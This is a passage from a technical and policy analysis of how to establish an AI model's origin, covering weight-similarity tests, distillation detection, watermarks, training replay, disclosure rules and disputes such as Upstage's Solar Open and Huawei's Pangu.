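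The tool still labelled Monarch-7B "ambiguous". It calls a model a merge only if a mixture of parents explains the weights at least 30% better than the best single parent. An ordinary fine-tune can reach about 25% by chance, and Monarch-7B reached 22%, partly because its author's merging method had added random noise. The tool also depends on someone naming the right candidate parents. When the researchers left out another model's true parent, the tool gave a 44% share to one of that model's grandparents.

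### False accusations

Suppose a test has a 1% false-positive rate. An agency that uses it to compare 1,000 unrelated models with a banned base model should expect about ten false matches. If the agency also tests 20 real descendants of the base model and the test detects them all, about a third of the matches will be wrong. If it tests only five real descendants, about two-thirds will be wrong, even though the test's error rate is the same.

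Checking a model against many bases raises the chance of a false match. If each comparison has a 1% error rate and errors are independent, an unrelated model has a 31% chance of matching at least one of 37 bases.

modelDNA's record of no false matches in 107 comparisons is good, but it can't rule out a rate of this size. A test with a true error rate of 2.8% would get through 107 independent comparisons without a mistake about one time in 20. The comparisons weren't even independent, because the same few models appeared in many of them. Thakur and Khoury are frank about this problem in their own work. One of their benchmarks has 84 unrelated pairs but only three independent reference models. By their formula, the seven unrelated models in the Llama 2 study can't support a p-value below 1 in 8, however wide the gap between the scores looks.

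The p-values from Zhu and colleagues' test are the best answer to this objection. Comparing every pair of the 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face would take about 4 × 10^12 comparisons, and a p-value of 10^-308 would still be overwhelming evidence after correcting for that many comparisons. An agency could use a quick tool to find suspicious pairs and then confirm them with this test, at least where the two architectures match.

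### Calibration and the option not to answer

A similarity score means little without knowing how high unrelated models usually score. One of modelDNA's measurements is how the spread of the attention weights varies from layer to layer. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this pattern stays highly stable during training, which makes it attractive as a fingerprint. Bin Adil and Aamir quote a range of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. But in Chen and colleagues' data, six of the 27 unrelated pairs scored above 0.9, including Llama 2 and DeepSeek's early model at 0.96. A public accusation against Huawei in 2025 relied on a score of 0.927.

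A tool is calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 90% of the pairs it gives a 90% chance of being related really are. modelDNA combines its four measurements into one probability using a formula that its developers fitted to artificial models. They acknowledge that 13 real descendants are too few to check the percentages, and advise users to trust the ranking of candidates more than the exact figures. When a measurement is unavailable, the tool substitutes the average for unrelated pairs, which makes an accusation less likely.

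modelDNA reports a match only at 90% or above, and calls anything between 50% and 90% suggestive but not conclusive. A tool without such a middle category would have to turn weak evidence into either an accusation or a clean result. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error their tool could make, which is sensible for a public website that anyone can use against a competitor. A defence ministry might worry more about missing a descendant. It could reasonably set a lower threshold, provided that it treated the extra matches as reasons to ask developers for their training records and not as grounds for a ban.

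### Family trees

With enough comparisons, researchers can arrange a collection of models into a tree. Suppose training model A produces B, and training B produces C. Each round of training moves the weights 1 unit, and the two moves are at right angles. A and C are then √2, or about 1.4, units apart, so connecting the nearest neighbours gives the chain A–B–C. The distances don't show which model came first. C could be the original, or B could be the parent of both.

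Horwitz and colleagues recovered family trees for large collections of models, showing which models descended from which. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the method combined distances between weights with assumptions about the usual structure of model families. Tracing distillation remained unsolved, as did tracing undocumented merges, which have no single place on a tree. Bin Adil and Aamir's public map shows merged models with several parents, but covers only 55 models.

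### What a match leaves open

A match between two models is evidence that their weights have a common source. It doesn't show which model came first, since Thakur and Khoury's score, like cosine similarity, doesn't depend on the order in which the models are compared. Release dates help only a little, because a company can train a model long before publishing it.

Two models' weights can match even if neither model is the other's parent. An American start-up's fine-tune of Llama-3.3-70B would match DeepSeek's distilled version of the same model, although neither company used the other's work and their common ancestor is American. An official who tested the start-up's model only against a list of Chinese models would correctly find a match, but could easily conclude, wrongly, that the start-up had built on DeepSeek's model.

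Weights also hold no reliable record of who ran the training, where the computers were or who paid for them, and they cannot show whether the developer had permission to use the original model. Composer 2 would match Kimi K2.5 equally well whether Cursor had a commercial agreement with Moonshot or had ignored the licence.

### Heavy retraining, partial reuse and closed weights

The published tests cover light fine-tuning far more than heavy retraining. Llemma, whose retraining amounted to 37.5% of its ancestor's training, is among their hardest cases on a full-sized public model. If Cursor's figure is right, Composer 2's retraining was about eight times as heavy as Llemma's, relative to the original training. Composer 2's ancestry might still show in its weights, but Llemma's result is weak evidence for that.

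Some tests can't compare models with different architectures. Thakur and Khoury's test, for example, requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width. The second version of Zhu and colleagues' test doesn't require this, and it can also identify individual parts copied from one model to another. Zhu and colleagues used it to match the layers of Llama 3.2 3B to the specific layers of Llama 3.1 8B from which Meta had made them. They also identified components of StripedHyena, a model with a partly different design, that came from Mistral 7B. A ministry that bans foreign components, as South Korea's did in its competition, would need a test that can identify copied parts. Thakur and Khoury's score rises with the share of copied blocks but doesn't show which blocks were copied.

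These methods all need the weights of both models, or at least measurements taken from them, so outsiders can't use them on a model that a company offers only as an online service. Tests that use only outputs tend to be less exact. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) ranked the true base among the top two candidates for all five distilled DeepSeek models tested, but ranked it first for only one.

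HuRef lets a developer cooperate without giving up its weights. It converts the model's fingerprint into a picture of a dog, with similar dogs for related models, and adds a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a calculation without seeing its private inputs. In a trial, 72 college-educated people each answered 51 questions about such pictures and got about 95% right. The image generator sometimes draws similar dogs for unrelated models, so the picture would be better as a public label than as evidence. A regulator would also have to require developers to take part, because developers with something to hide are unlikely to volunteer.

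### Attempts at disguise

Most of the public models in these studies came from developers who had no reason to hide the models' ancestry, but a ban based on ancestry would give some developers a reason to do so. Thakur and Khoury tried to suppress their own signal in a small network. Lowering the score to the level of an unrelated model raised the network's error by 1.5%, and getting it reliably below that level raised the error by 12%. A 1.5% increase is not much of a deterrent. They caution that other attacks or larger models could give different results.

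Bin Adil and Aamir cite published attacks that defeated fingerprints researchers had believed robust, so they report several kinds of evidence separately. Low direct similarity combined with high similarity on features that survive rewriting is suspicious in itself, because ordinary training rarely produces it. Failing to find a match is much weaker evidence than finding one, because the model could be original, its parent could be missing from the database, the tool could be unable to handle its architecture, or someone could have disguised it.

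### The four example models

| Model | Likely result | Closest published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Strong match with the base | Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995 |
| Retrained | Match with the base, possibly much weaker on some measures | Llemma's p-value was still below 10^-308 |
| Merged | Match with the base and both parents, in equal shares | The tool recovered Monarch-7B's shares to within 0.011 |
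| Distilled | No match with the base | Distilled students scored 0.002 |

The tuned, retrained and merged models all match the base, but this links them to country X only because the developer there published the base under its own name. If that developer had secretly built the base from another country's model, the tests would trace them to that model instead, provided it was in the database.

The result for the merged model also depends on which parents are available. If the developer in Z never published its descendant, an investigator would have samples only from the base and the tuned model. The best fit would then be half tuned model and half base, with a large unexplained remainder. From this, the investigator could establish descent from X but would miss the contribution from Z.

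These tests check whether one model's weights came from another's, so they are correct to find no match for the distilled model, which took none of its weights from the base. If its developer had distilled into a downloaded model, the tests would have matched it to that model. DeepSeek made one of its distilled models by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on text from R1, and Chen and colleagues' measure gave the distilled model a score of 0.999 against the Qwen model. The measure identified the source of the starting weights but gave no sign that R1 had produced the training text.

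## Distillation and tests that use only a model's outputs

A distilled student may contain none of its teacher's weights, so evidence of a link between them has to come from the two models' outputs. Outsiders can also use output tests on models whose weights they can't download, such as Composer 2.

### How a student learns from a teacher

A developer who runs the teacher on its own computers can see the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Suppose the teacher continues "The weather was cold and" with "grey" at 50%, "windy" at 30% and "wet" at 20%, while the student has them at 20%, 30% and 50%. The usual measure of the gap, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is:

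0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.2) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.27

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. Developers often soften the teacher's probabilities first, here to about 42%, 32% and 26%, so that the student learns more from the less likely words.

With access only to text, the student trains on the one word that the teacher picked, which makes that word more probable. Over many answers, "grey" turns up about half the time, so the student moves towards the same probabilities but needs much more text to reach them. *Watermark Basins* (2026) points out that reasoning models make this easier because their written-out steps give the student far more to imitate than a bare answer. A student can also learn from a teacher that only grades its work. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) hid a pattern in a teacher's numerical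 scores and later detected it in the students.

All of these methods train the student to match the teacher's answers, not its weights, so a student that starts from random numbers ends up with different weights from the teacher's. The distilled students that scored near zero in Thakur and Khoury's test had trained on their teachers' softened probabilities, so even this fuller access left no visible trace in the weights.

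### Whether a teacher's origin should pass to its student

The argument for giving the student the teacher's origin is that the student's skills came from the teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a competitor can use distillation to acquire cheaply what would otherwise require new architectures or datasets. The base in X generated every token that the distilled example trained on. If the student doesn't inherit the teacher's origin, a company can also escape a ban on the base by generating text with it and training a new network on that text, which costs about $430,000 in computing in this example.

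The argument against counting all text written by other models as part of a model's origin is that almost every recent model has learned from some, so nearly every new model would have several origins. In the supplement to its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek said that V3's pretraining data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

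Deliberate distillation can make a model's origins just as complicated. The programming model X-Coder started from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and trained on answers that several reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, gave to prompts from OpenAI's o3-mini. Rawat and colleagues had trouble finding pairs of models for their experiments where neither had trained on the other's outputs. They relied mainly on models from different American companies, whose legal terms make such training less likely.

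Requiring a minimum amount of imitation would narrow the rule, but the minimum should be higher than the amount needed for detection. Rawat and colleagues could identify a small student's teacher after the student had trained on just 32 examples, which is far too few to transfer much skill. A more defensible rule would require that the imitation be deliberate, as Gemma's licence does, and that it make up a large share of the student's training. Even then, someone would have to prove where the training text came from.

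### Counting matching answers

The simplest output tests are designed to detect models derived from another model's weights, rather than models trained on its outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same short, random prompts, which have no obvious continuation, to the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated control models. The test compares only the first token of each answer.

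Suppose the suspect matches the possible parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 540. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would appear less than once in 5,000 tries. The test compares the possible parent with every control in this way, using a stricter standard to allow for the number of comparisons, and reports it as a parent only if it beats them all.

Across two collections with more than 600 models in total, each with at most 4 billion parameters, 90% to 95% of the parents that the test identified were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true descendants. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of identified parents that were correct fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other, which included specialised models for subjects such as medicine and coding.

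In the more varied collection, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of descendants found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of accusations that were correct from 95% to 92%. The extra prompts revealed smaller similarities that were real, but some had nothing to do with descent.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that two versions of Pythia-1.4B trained separately on nearly the same text matched on 79.8% of prompts. One real fine-tune of Pythia-1.4B matched it on only 77.1%. By Nikolić and colleagues' statistics, there would be about a 1 in 100,000 chance of the separately trained models being this similar by luck. That calculation is correct, but the similarity came from shared training data rather than shared weights.

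### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this problem by using the order of the training data, which separate training runs don't share because developers normally shuffle the data. A model memorizes text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. The original developer can therefore take a sample of its training examples, measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and check whether the probabilities rise with the examples' positions in the training order. An independent model should show no such trend, even if it was trained on the same text in another order.

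The trend is usually tiny, but it is easy to detect in a large sample. A correlation of 0.01 across a million examples is about 10 standard deviations from zero, because 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families with public training data, the p-value was about 10^-8 or lower in all but six cases. The three clearest failures had become much worse than their base models at predicting ordinary text.

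The signal can also survive long retraining. One OLMo model still showed the order of its first pass through the data after training on 2.3 trillion more tokens (p < 10^-4). This is encouraging for the retrained example, but OLMo's own developer did the extra training, and a different company's data might erase more of the signal.

The test also works when a service returns only text, because the tester can estimate probabilities from sampled words. Kuditipudi and colleagues put the cost of testing one commercial model this way at about $180 in May 2025. The main obstacle is that the test requires the training record, which few developers publish. Moonshot could run this test on Composer 2, but an American agency would need Moonshot's help. The record must also be accurate. The test gave strong evidence that one widely used Pythia model was trained on a different dataset from the one named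 in its documentation.

A low p-value shows that the suspect model depends in some way on the original training run. Copied weights are the most likely reason, but a model distilled from the original also depends on that run, so the test doesn't strictly rule out distillation.

### Fingerprints made from answers

TokenPrint, Wu and colleagues' method, compares two models on 250 fixed prompts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is". For each prompt, it takes each model's 20 top-ranked tokens and divides the number of tokens that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. Two lists with 10 tokens in common score 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33. It then subtracts the overlap between the same models' lists for mismatched prompts, to correct for words that both models rank highly whatever the prompt.

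| Relationship between the models | Average corrected score |
|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.33 |
| Same developer | 0.25 to 0.28 |
| No documented relationship | 0.17 |

The top two averages each come from only three pairs. But models that different organisations trained on the same public dataset, the Pile, also scored far above unrelated models, so the effect of shared data seems real. An official who saw a score of 0.34 could not tell whether a model was a descendant or had been trained independently on the same data.

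In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare whole answers. They ask each model 600 questions, use another model to turn each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and compress all these numbers into a short list that they call the model's DNA. Among 305 models, related pairs ranked above unrelated ones about 99% of the time. But the unrelated pairs were chosen at random, so they probably included few hard cases like the two Pythia models.

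Distances between these lists would be a bad measure of how much a developer has changed a model. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 10 examples moved its DNA by 0.69, and using 10,000 examples moved it by only 0.80.

Output fingerprints don't necessarily reveal a teacher, either. LLM DNA placed the Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 close to other Qwen models. TokenPrint found one case in which a distilled model was modestly closer to the teacher than its base was. DeepSeek's distilled Llama gave the same first token as DeepSeek-V3 on 79% of prompts, compared with 69% for the base Llama. But Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which is not one of DeepSeek's distilled models, matched V3 on 86%.

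### Tests that name a teacher

Rawat and colleagues get a clearer signal by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself, or with a similar model, to see what changed during training. They measure each model's loss on a possible teacher's answers, where lower loss means better prediction.

| Possible teacher | Earlier version's loss | Student's loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
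| B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

In this invented example, the student predicts B's answers better than A's, but B's answers were already easy to predict. Training improved its predictions of A's answers far more, so A is the more likely teacher. In experiments where the teacher was Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B, the researchers identified it every time using this improvement, but never using the student's loss alone.

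The method also correctly identified R1, out of ten candidates, as the source for seven public models trained on its outputs. Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning. This is a serious limitation for the current dispute, because American companies generally hide the full reasoning of their closed models.

Deciding whether a model had a teacher is harder than choosing between candidate teachers. With R1 among the candidates, the test confirmed it as the teacher of six of the seven models, and with R1 removed, the test made no false attributions. But its threshold worked poorly for teachers it had not been calibrated on. For such teachers in the controlled experiments, the test named a wrong teacher for five of the 19 students when the real one was not among the candidates.

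Rawat and colleagues also tested models with disputed histories. R1 was the best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which came out two months after R1. OpenAI's o1 and an earlier QwQ model ranked near the top of the matches for R1 itself. The researchers, one of whom works at OpenAI, call these results preliminary because real models may have several teachers, and those teachers may have learned from one another.

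Other methods are less demanding. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) compares grammatical patterns and needs only text from the student and the possible teachers. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) trains one stand-in model to imitate the student and another to imitate the possible teacher, then compares which sub-networks become active in each. It reports 100% accuracy, but it tested only one teacher, R1, and one family of students.

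*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) attributed two students of a GPT model, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, to GPT. LLM DNA grouped distilled models with their base instead. Both methods use outputs, but the first traced models to their teacher and the second to their base, so a law that relied on "output similarity" would need to name the method.

### Watermarks that carry over

A teacher's developer can also plant evidence in advance. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the watermark that future Claude models will use. When several words would fit equally well, a secret key and the preceding few words determine which one the model picks. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can check whether a long passage follows it.

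A student trained on watermarked text can pick up the watermark, which researchers call radioactivity. *TextSeal* (2026) tests for this by feeding the teacher's text to the student, recording the student's most likely word at each position, and checking whether those words tend to match the ones the watermark's key selects. All three watermarks in its experiment carried over to the student. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites earlier work that detected radioactivity with p-values below 10^-30, even when the test prompts differed from the training data.

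A trace of the teacher's watermark in a student model is probably the best available evidence of a particular teacher, but it can't reveal training on text from before the watermark existed. Code and factual answers allow few choices of wording, so they carry little of the watermark, and code is one of the things distillers most want. Further training or deliberate removal can also weaken the trace.

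Watermarks may also become less useful as evidence of intent. The EU has required AI providers to mark generated content since August 2026, so more marked text will reach the public web. A developer who scrapes it could end up with traces of Claude in a model without ever querying Claude.

### Telling weights, data and imitation apart

Similar answers can come from shared weights, shared training data or imitation, and no output test described here distinguishes all three. The training-order test largely rules out shared data. Rawat and colleagues' test is evidence of imitation, but a student that learned from a close relative of the named teacher could give much the same result. For open-weight models, an investigator can compare weights as well as outputs. A match with the base model's weights shows descent from it. If the weights don't match but output tests strongly indicate a teacher,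 distillation is the likelier explanation.

The table shows the results to expect for the four examples, if the developer in X shares its training record.

| Model | Matching answers | Training order | Base tested as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Probable match | Strong match | Match if the base wrote the new training text |
| Retrained | Possible match | Probable match | Match if the base wrote much of the new text |
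| Merged | Probable match | Strong match | Depends on how its parents were tuned |
| Distilled | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probable match, with a suitable comparison model |

Even the last test is hard to apply to the distilled model. The model's weights began as random numbers, so it has no earlier trained version, and the tester would have to find an independent model that resembles it.

### The allegations against Chinese developers

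In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo in which he described "industrial-scale campaigns" to steal American models and promised to coordinate a response with companies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026). The security agencies issued their advisory in September.

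The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report in November repeated the charge that Chinese developers harvested model outputs through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. It also found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models, so some of the American contribution may not have been stolen.

DeepSeek has denied part of this. During peer review of its *Nature* paper, it told referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. That denial predates the 2026 accusations and doesn't address the alleged fake accounts.

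The companies' evidence comes mostly from account records and network addresses, not from tests on the finished models. These records can show that someone collected many answers, but they are weaker evidence of how much those answers contributed to a particular model. Outsiders also can't check the records.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April 2026 as part of a package of export-control bills. If enacted, the act would set up a process for the government to deter Chinese theft of AI models.

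The scope of any such law depends on how it defines theft. A definition based on conduct, such as opening fake accounts, would cover a developer that harvested Claude's answers that way but not one that found them on public web pages. Enforcing a definition based on what the finished model learned would require the detectors described above, which are weakest when the teacher's reasoning is hidden. Under either definition, the government could punish a developer without deciding where the developer's model comes from.

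### How an outputs rule would change a model's origin

If outputs determine a model's origin, Kimi K3 is partly American, provided the agencies are right about it. If weights determine origin, K3 is Chinese unless its weights came from somewhere else. The distilled model in the example likewise comes from X if outputs determine origin and from Y if weights do.

K3's American share would make no difference under a ban on any model with a Chinese connection. It would matter under a purchasing preference that gave credit for American content, because Moonshot could cite the US government's advisory as evidence that K3 qualified. Congress could deny credit for anything a developer took by fraud, but officials would then have to separate stolen text from text the developer bought or found online.

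Congress could instead count Chinese teacher models and ignore American ones. A model that an American developer distills from a Chinese model would then count as Chinese, and a model that a Chinese developer distills from an American model would still count as Chinese.

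## Declaring a model's origin and settling disputes about it

Any rule about a model's origin needs a way for sellers to state it and for someone else to check it. Customs officials seldom learn much about origin by examining goods, since steel bolts from two countries can look identical. They rely mostly on signed statements, company records and the threat of penalties.

### How importers prove origin

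Under the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, an importer who wants the lower duty needs a certification of origin, which the producer, the exporter or the importer can sign. The certification has no official form, but it must include nine pieces of information, including the goods' tariff classification and the origin rule they meet. The signer also accepts responsibility for proving what the certification states.

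That promise matters more than the form. Companies must keep the documents that support a certification for at least five years. Customs can send the producer questions or ask to visit the factory, and can refuse the lower duty if the producer doesn't cooperate. An officer who doubted that the loaf in the earlier example was Canadian would ask for invoices to see whether the bakery bought flour or part-baked bread.

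Under US customs law, the penalty for misstating the origin of goods depends on how much the company was at fault. Suppose an importer misstates the origin of $100,000 of car parts and avoids a 2.5% duty ($2,500). The maximum penalty is twice the lost duty for negligence ($5,000), four times for gross negligence ($10,000) and the full domestic value of the goods for fraud. A company that reports its own mistake before an investigation starts usually pays far less.

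These formulas would not work for open-weight models, because the duty on a free download is zero, and so is any multiple of it. Government purchasing law would work better. A vendor that sells software under the Trade Agreements Act certifies the software's origin, and if it knowingly certifies a false one, it can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. An agency could use the same law against a vendor that lied about a model's base, if the contract required the vendor to disclose the base.

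### Documents that accompany a model

For most models, the nearest thing to a certificate is the base-model field on Hugging Face, which most publishers leave blank. Many publishers also write a model card, a page that describes the model's training, intended uses and test results. Both are useful when the publisher is honest, but nobody signs them, and publishers have no duty to keep the records that would back them up.

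An AI bill of materials would record the same information more systematically. It adapts a practice from ordinary software, where a supplier lists every component in a product so that customers can find the ones with known flaws. CycloneDX, a common format for such lists, already lets suppliers record a component's ancestors. An amendment filed with the House Committee on Rules (2026) in June would set minimum contents for the Defense Department's version, requiring the supplier to describe pretrained foundation models, models fine-tuned for the department and models trained internally.

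A contractor could complete that list honestly and still omit the base model if a start-up had sold it a tuned model as the start-up's own work. Suppliers can mislead importers in the same way, which is why customs officials can trace records back to the producer. An AI bill of materials wouldn't be much better than a model card unless whoever checked it had a similar power.

Signed weights solve the narrower problem of detecting whether a file has changed since the developer signed it. The developer runs the weight file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters, and signs the string with a secret key. Anyone can recompute the string and check it against the signature. If even one weight has changed, the string will be different. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025.

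A valid signature shows that the file is exactly the one the key's owner signed, but not how the owner made it. The developer in Y could download the base, change one weight, sign the result with its own key and falsely call it original, and the signature would still be valid.

Signatures are more useful for establishing a model's origin when developers also sign statements about its ancestry. If the developer in Y signs a statement that the tuned model began as the file with a particular hash, and the developer in X signed that same file, a buyer can trace the tuned model back to X without relying on names. The buyer still has to trust Y's statement, but comparing the two models' weights would probably expose a false one.

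### Replaying part of the training

Training records can support the stronger claim that the weights came from a particular training run. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) described this method in *Proof-of-Learning*. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and records which data it used and in what order. A verifier later loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the result with the saved copy.

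For the example base model, 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints would be 15 billion tokens apart. Replaying the training between two consecutive checkpoints would take about 2,000 hours on the chip used in the earlier estimates and cost about $5,500. Replaying twenty such intervals would cost about $110,000, or 2% of the cost of the original training.

Suppose the developer in X had secretly started from another company's weights. To claim it had trained from scratch, it would need to invent a history leading from random numbers to those weights. If it hid the substitution in one interval, 20 random checks would miss it 98% of the time. But the weights would change enormously in that interval, and Jia and colleagues have the verifier replay the intervals with the largest changes first. If the developer instead spread the false history over 200 intervals, each change would look less suspicious,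 but 20 random checks would miss all 200 only about 1% of the time.

A forger can exploit this comparison because computers round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the verifier has to accept a near match. In *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang, Jia and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original method, described forgeries that took much less computation than real training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds a test of whether a checkpoint predicts unusually well the data it has supposedly just trained on, as a real one should. This makes it harder to invent an order of training.

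Replaying also requires the training data, which most developers treat as a trade secret, so they would have to trust the verifier with it. Replaying can't show where the computers were, so an auditor would also need the kind of records customs officers already use, such as bills from a data centre.

The table applies this to the four example models, at the same prices as before.

| Model | What a verifier could repeat | Approximate cost | What the verifier would still take on trust |
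|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | All the added training | $8,000 | Where the developer ran it |
| Retrained | 2% of the added training | $44,000 | The other 98%, and where the developer ran it |
| Merged | The whole merge | A few dollars | How the developers in Y and Z made its parents |
| Distilled | 2% of the student's training | $4,000 | Which model wrote the training text |

The merged model has the weakest claim to a new origin but is the easiest to verify, because averaging the same files in the same way should reproduce it exactly. For the distilled model, a perfect replay would show that its weights began as random numbers, but a verifier would need separate records to identify its teacher.

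### The American disclosure plan

In November 2026, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering making US companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. According to The Jerusalem Post's version of the story, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, the Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed the plan, and companies would post the information on their websites. The aim was to discourage the use of Chinese AI without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters relied on three unnamed people and could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would go through a formal rulemaking.

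As described, the plan has a declaration but no record-keeping, audits or penalties. It may not need them for a company like Airbnb, which has disclosed that its customer-service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses a limited number of "China-origin" ones. Airbnb did not define either term, and Reuters reported no definition in the plan.

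The lack of a definition matters more for a company whose programmers use Composer 2, because the company might have to disclose that it uses a Chinese model, or might reasonably say that it uses an American one. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a longer copy of the Reuters story, reports that a US government website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. It also quotes John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, calling disclosure "an important step".

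Two days after the Reuters story, the House committees published their own report. Its 12 recommendations include an AI bill of materials and a standard for where companies source models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The sourcing standard could supply the missing definition of a model's origin if its drafters covered modified models.

### Upstage and the layer norms

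South Korea has had to settle this kind of question under a deadline. In 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to compete to build a national foundation model. The ministry wanted models that Korean teams had designed and pretrained, and it excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign ones. People called this the "from scratch" requirement, but it was unclear how much foreign material an otherwise new model could contain.

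On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the Korean start-up Sionic AI, accused one of the teams, Upstage, of breaking the rule by deriving its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu. Ko's main evidence was a cosine similarity of 0.989 between the two models' layer norms, which are short lists of numbers that rescale the signal as it passes between parts of the network. Ko also pointed to a Zhipu copyright notice in Upstage's published code.

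A score of 0.989 is much weaker evidence of a shared origin for layer norms than for most weights, which start as random numbers. Developers normally start every number in a layer norm at exactly 1, and training often leaves the numbers positive and fairly close together, so two unrelated models can easily end up with similar layer norms.

Suppose the layer norms of two unrelated models are:

[0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0]
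[1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 1.1]

Their cosine similarity is 4 ÷ 4.02, or 0.995, although the two models have changed completely different numbers. Subtracting the average of 1 leaves only the changes:

[−0.1, 0.1, 0, 0]
[0, 0, −0.1, 0.1]

The similarity between these is 0. Thakur and Khoury's method subtracts an average for much the same reason.

Upstage replied the next day at a public session that it also streamed online. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented training logs and checkpoints, and pointed out that layer norms make up only about 0.0004% of the model. Another Korean developer repeated Ko's comparison with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, a model nobody suspected of being related to either one, and also got a very high similarity score. Subtracting the averages removed most of the similarity. On 3 January, Ko apologised for making the accusation without checking it carefully enough.

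The comparison with Phi was probably the most convincing part of the defence, because anyone could repeat it and it removed the main reason for suspecting Upstage. The training logs were positive evidence that Upstage had trained the model itself, but viewers had to trust that they were genuine. The copyright notice showed only that Upstage had reused some of Zhipu's code. Developers share code freely, and it is separate from the weights.

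### Naver's borrowed image encoder

Another of the five teams, Naver Cloud, faced an accusation based on a very similar number. Its entry used a vision encoder, a component that turns images into a form the language model can process. Critics reported a cosine similarity of 0.995 between this encoder and the one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL.

This time the high score did indicate a shared origin, because a vision encoder has hundreds of millions of weights and nearly all of them start as random numbers. Subtracting the averages also left the similarity at about 0.99, whereas it had almost eliminated the similarity in Upstage's case.

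Naver did not deny this. It said it had chosen a proven external encoder for compatibility and efficiency, and had built the language model, the core of the system, from scratch. It compared the language model to a brain and the encoder to an optic nerve.

The dispute about the rule remained. On 15 January, the ministry announced that Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research would continue. Naver Cloud had scored well enough to join them, but the ministry eliminated it for lack of originality. The ministry explained that teams could use open-source designs but had to reset the weights and train them again. Naver accepted the decision and did not try to re-enter the competition.

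The ministry's standard is clear and fairly easy to check, but it would have been fairer to state it this precisely before the teams trained their models. Naver's admission established where the encoder came from, but an official still had to decide whether that disqualified the whole model, a question that better statistics could not have settled.

### Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture of experts with 72 billion parameters, while Qwen2.5-14B uses all of its roughly 14 billion parameters for every token. HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning that it copied parts of the smaller model to make the experts of the larger one and then trained the larger model further.

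The evidence was the correlation of 0.927 mentioned earlier. HonestAGI measured how widely the attention weights were spread in each of the 48 layers of both models, then compared the two sequences. The group argued that correlations between unrelated models were usually much lower.

Correlation subtracts the averages, so this measure avoids the mistake in the Upstage case. But two short sequences can correlate strongly just because both rise or fall with depth. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 4, 4 have a correlation of 0.91, although all they share is that neither ever falls. If training usually makes later layers more spread out than earlier ones, many unrelated models will have similar curves.

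Several of the unrelated model pairs that Chen and colleagues tested scored above 0.9, so Pangu's score is a reason to investigate but far too weak to support a public accusation.

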